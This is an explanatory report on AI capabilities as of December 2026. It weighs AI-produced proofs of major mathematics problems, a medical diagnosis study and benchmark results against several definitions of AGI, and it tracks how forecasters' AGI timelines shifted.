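| Property | State in early December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering | Reached in mathematics and theoretical computer science, not shown in most fields | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, but METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful |
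| Use of every interface open to a person at a computer | Partly reached | GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer |
| Independent work for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed | Reached for much software that a program can check, not in general | Agents often finish huge software projects of this kind, but in July the best model completed every part of a month-long office task only about 3% of the time |
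| Control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | Partly reached | A robot model succeeded at 60–80% of tasks that were new to it or to the robot |

No model on public sale had all four properties. Anthropic expected them in late 2026 or early 2027, so its forecast period has a few months left. AI companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. For example, an unreleased version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis. But METR had data on Anthropic's unreleased models when it studied the company's research up to late October, and staff told METR that AI had made few contributions entirely on its own.

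Anthropic's list describes a single system, but the evidence in the table comes from several. The AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The solution appeared within days of the claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, but a more capable internal model had found it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The robot results come from a small model that another company built to move arms and grippers.

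The third property is less demanding than working without human help, because Anthropic's definition lets the system ask questions, as an employee would. According to OpenAI's records, its agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours without human help. Some of the failed tasks may have needed only an answer to a question, but others needed a person to notice and correct a mistake, which the definition doesn't allow for.

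### The proofs of 2026

In July Wiblin was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. The best-known result then was OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. A month later OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

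The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the most famous of the seven problems. It concerns the zeta function, which for real numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. Those points determine how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from the usual estimate.

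On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved the lower bound on the fraction of zeros that obey it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof he had developed with Claude.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement. They used several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

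The work took about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. By the end Claude was well ahead of him, and he doesn't yet understand all of the proof. This is research at the highest level, but an expert chose the direction, so it doesn't show that Claude could have managed the project alone.

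Mathematicians also want to know how original the ideas are. On 6 October OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that this earlier proof combined many things people had already toyed with. His first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it worked completely differently. Wiblin had said in July that a flash of insight would change his forecast more than a methodical search through known techniques. Nobody can yet say whether the Riemann proof contains one, because mathematicians are still turning the code into an argument people can follow.

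They are also checking a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and had shown it to colleagues months earlier. If the proof is correct, it would show that a person can reach the result too, but that would hardly weaken the case that Claude works at the level of the best mathematicians.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also released on 6 October, is clearer evidence of originality. The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. For this problem, a standard method always achieves at least about 88% of the best possible result. The proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz,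 who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of another Millennium Prize problem. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November (Dan Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*), but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relied on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. It requires proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

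These results came sooner than most people expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, had given a 10% chance that a human or an AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

These results are much weaker evidence of general ability. Each problem had an exact statement and an answer that a program could check, which makes these problems extreme examples of verifiable tasks. Understanding AI suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding. In July, Wiblin had already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, and was instead watching how it performed at messy work.

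### Diagnosis

Medicine is a better test of breadth, because a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests are worth ordering. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study published in Science on 22 October. Microsoft AI's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through the same kind of simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis.

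| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The emergency cases are better evidence of generality, since a system could do well on published puzzles and badly on ordinary patients. On the hard cases, the lead over physicians looks smaller than it once did. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported a success rate of up to 85%, more than four times that of experienced physicians. In the new study the ratio is 2.3, mainly because the physicians did better. Reference materials may have helped them.

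The study used generalists for comparison, but a hospital would send many of the hard cases to a specialist. Simulated patients also don't leave out symptoms, refuse tests or come back a month later with something new. These cases have known correct diagnoses, so developers can train for diagnosis much as they train for coding. The study therefore shows expert performance at one important part of a doctor's job.

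### The other definitions

| Definition | State in early December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI, as in Amodei's 2024 essay | Not reached | The same gaps as in Anthropic's list, with a higher standard for intellect |
| AGI (Hassabis) | Not reached | No new theory comparable to general relativity, and no robot with an athlete's skill |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Not reached | Agents still fail at ordinary tasks, such as ordering a café's food on time |
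| Automation of 99% of fully remote jobs | Not reached | Models do well on tasks that someone else has defined, but poorly on whole jobs |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI, 2018) | Not reached | Much of this work is physical or depends on running real organisations |

Hassabis wants AI to come up with the question as well as the answer, so even the Riemann proof doesn't meet his standard. By contrast, a model can fail Legg's test for minimal AGI because of one ordinary weakness. The café results are from July and may not hold for the newest models, but nobody has reported putting any model through months of adversarial testing of the kind Legg proposed.

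### The claim that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego think AGI had arrived even before these proofs. They made the case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (Nature, February 2026), which compares AI with an individual person rather than with the combined abilities of all people.

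On their account, general intelligence requires breadth, across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking or abilities beyond those of people. No person would pass if it did. Johnson, writing for the university, describes how they grade the evidence:

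| Level | What it requires | Their verdict on leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Reached |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent practical and creative reasoning | Reached |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary discoveries | Not reached, but few people reach it either |

As evidence for the first level, they could cite a test in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. They also answer common objections by applying them to people. Making things up doesn't rule out intelligence, they argue, because people have false memories. Nor does lacking a body, since nobody doubted the intelligence of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move. Since February, the proofs have arguably brought AI to the third level in mathematics.

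Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, that Chen and colleagues have weakened the original meaning of "AGI". The term used to require robust performance in unfamiliar situations, whereas benchmarks measure particular skills under controlled conditions, and companies train their models to do well on them. They add that similar answers can come from very different processes. In one experiment, language models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts.

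The Unique Games proof makes it hard to dismiss AI's mathematical results as rapid recombination of existing techniques, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues did in this reply. Their point about unfamiliar situations has held up better, as the café's invented floor plan shows.

Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection in *AI and the human mind*. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do. We can explain what a language model does as the statistical prediction of text, so he sees no need to suppose that it understands anything. He would accept AGI only if a system did something that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

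No machine could pass that test, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. People would fail it too if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Knowing how developers train a model also explains little about how it found a proof, and Bergen stresses that nobody has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is a mistake to treat a machine as intelligent because it behaves as if it were. He considers it circular to test language models for the outward signs of thought, since engineers built them to produce those signs. He makes an exception for coding. Code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code can, for practical purposes, do so.

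That exception covers much of what matters for forecasts. A proof that passes Lean is correct whether or not Claude understood it, and an employer deciding whether to automate a job would care about the results. Most timelines concern what AI can do, and on that question Chen and colleagues disagree with other forecasters mainly about the standard for AGI. If AGI means the breadth and depth of one person, their case is reasonable. But the comparison leaves out nearly everyone's ability to start an unfamiliar job and get better at it over several months.

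OpenAI's claim in September was vaguer. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term had contractual force under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer triggered anything. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Astra scored up to 99.9% on the test that ARC Prize runs, but ARC Prize warns that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

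### How the 2026 predictions turned out

| Prediction | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one person around the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei, October 2024: powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | Not testable, since it gives only an earliest date; no public model qualifies |
| Anthropic's website, March 2025: powerful AI will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 | Not fulfilled so far, with a few months left |
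| Anthropic's filing, March 2025: powerful AI will be built before the end of January 2029 | Open |
| Musk, January 2026: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | First date very likely to be missed; second open |

Musk has in effect conceded that his first prediction was wrong. In June 2026 he said that AI smarter than people in every way, including innovation, was "probably not more than a year or two away", according to NDTV. The date he gave was about 20 months away in April 2024, 11 to 23 months away in January 2026, and 12 to 24 months away in June 2026. His predicted date has therefore moved later almost as fast as time has passed.

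Anthropic's most firmly worded prediction could still come true, but that would require large improvements in open-ended work within a few months, or an unreleased model much more capable than any METR was told about in October. In November 2025, Greenblatt estimated about a 6% chance that the prediction would come true by July 2027.

### How expectations moved

Forecast dates for AGI moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 people found agents too unreliable to use, and many considered GPT-5 a flop. He then prepared a review of why timelines had lengthened, but by the time he published it in early 2026, programmers had discovered what Claude Opus 4.5 could do.

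The measured pace of progress had changed much less than opinion about AI. GPT-5 was on the existing trend, and the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising since September 2024 at two to three times its earlier rate. Part of the swing in opinion was a delayed reaction to steady improvement, which people noticed only once agents were reliable enough to be worth using.

In his second review, recorded on 3 July 2026, Wiblin moved his forecast about a year earlier. Useful agents had arrived roughly a year sooner than he might have guessed. AI companies' revenue had also grown faster than almost anyone expected, Anthropic was reporting faster research, and long chains of reasoning had turned out cheaper than he thought. The growth in time horizons didn't change his forecast, because he had predicted it. He took the poor results on messy work as evidence for a later date.

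He did see the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview, which brought six months of progress in three months, as a reason to expect AGI sooner. But he doubted that progress had permanently sped up, because Anthropic had probably trained a much larger model than before, and progress seemed to return to its old rate over the next two months. He said another acceleration would be a big deal, and METR's November assessment, which covered newer models, found one.

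Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, had already gone further. In a personal statement in March, he wrote that events were around the 90th percentile of his forecasts from 2019 and 2021, apparently meaning the fast end. He no longer saw strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon, and considered "1–4 year timelines" consistent with existing trends. This is a weaker claim than a prediction that it will arrive in that time.

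| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | Fully automated AI research | Plausible by 2029 or 2030 (January 2026) | Plausible in 2028 (July 2026) |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 (December 2025) | 65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
| Hassabis | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade (January 2026) | Within two to three years (October 2026) |

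Legg gave "minimal AGI", his undemanding version, a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but called that estimate provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). To test his own standard, he has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks AGI could come as early as 2028, according to NDTV.

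All three run or help to run companies that gain from the belief that AGI is close. But they had the same interest a year earlier, when some of their dates were later, so that interest can't easily explain the change.

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, still considers AGI a distant prospect, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the concept itself. Wiblin reports that some people in the industry think superintelligence is 15, 20 or even 25 years away, while others expect it in 2028. He sees a very real chance of a slower path that lasts until the mid-2030s.

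Much of that disagreement comes from questions already discussed, such as whether skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over and how far a shortage of chips would limit automated researchers. Wiblin adds the question of how many of a researcher's abilities AI needs before it can improve itself without people. It might have to match the insight of the field's few best scientists, or mediocre judgement in some parts of the job might be enough if there were enough copies working fast enough. He said he had no better idea of the answer than he had a year before.
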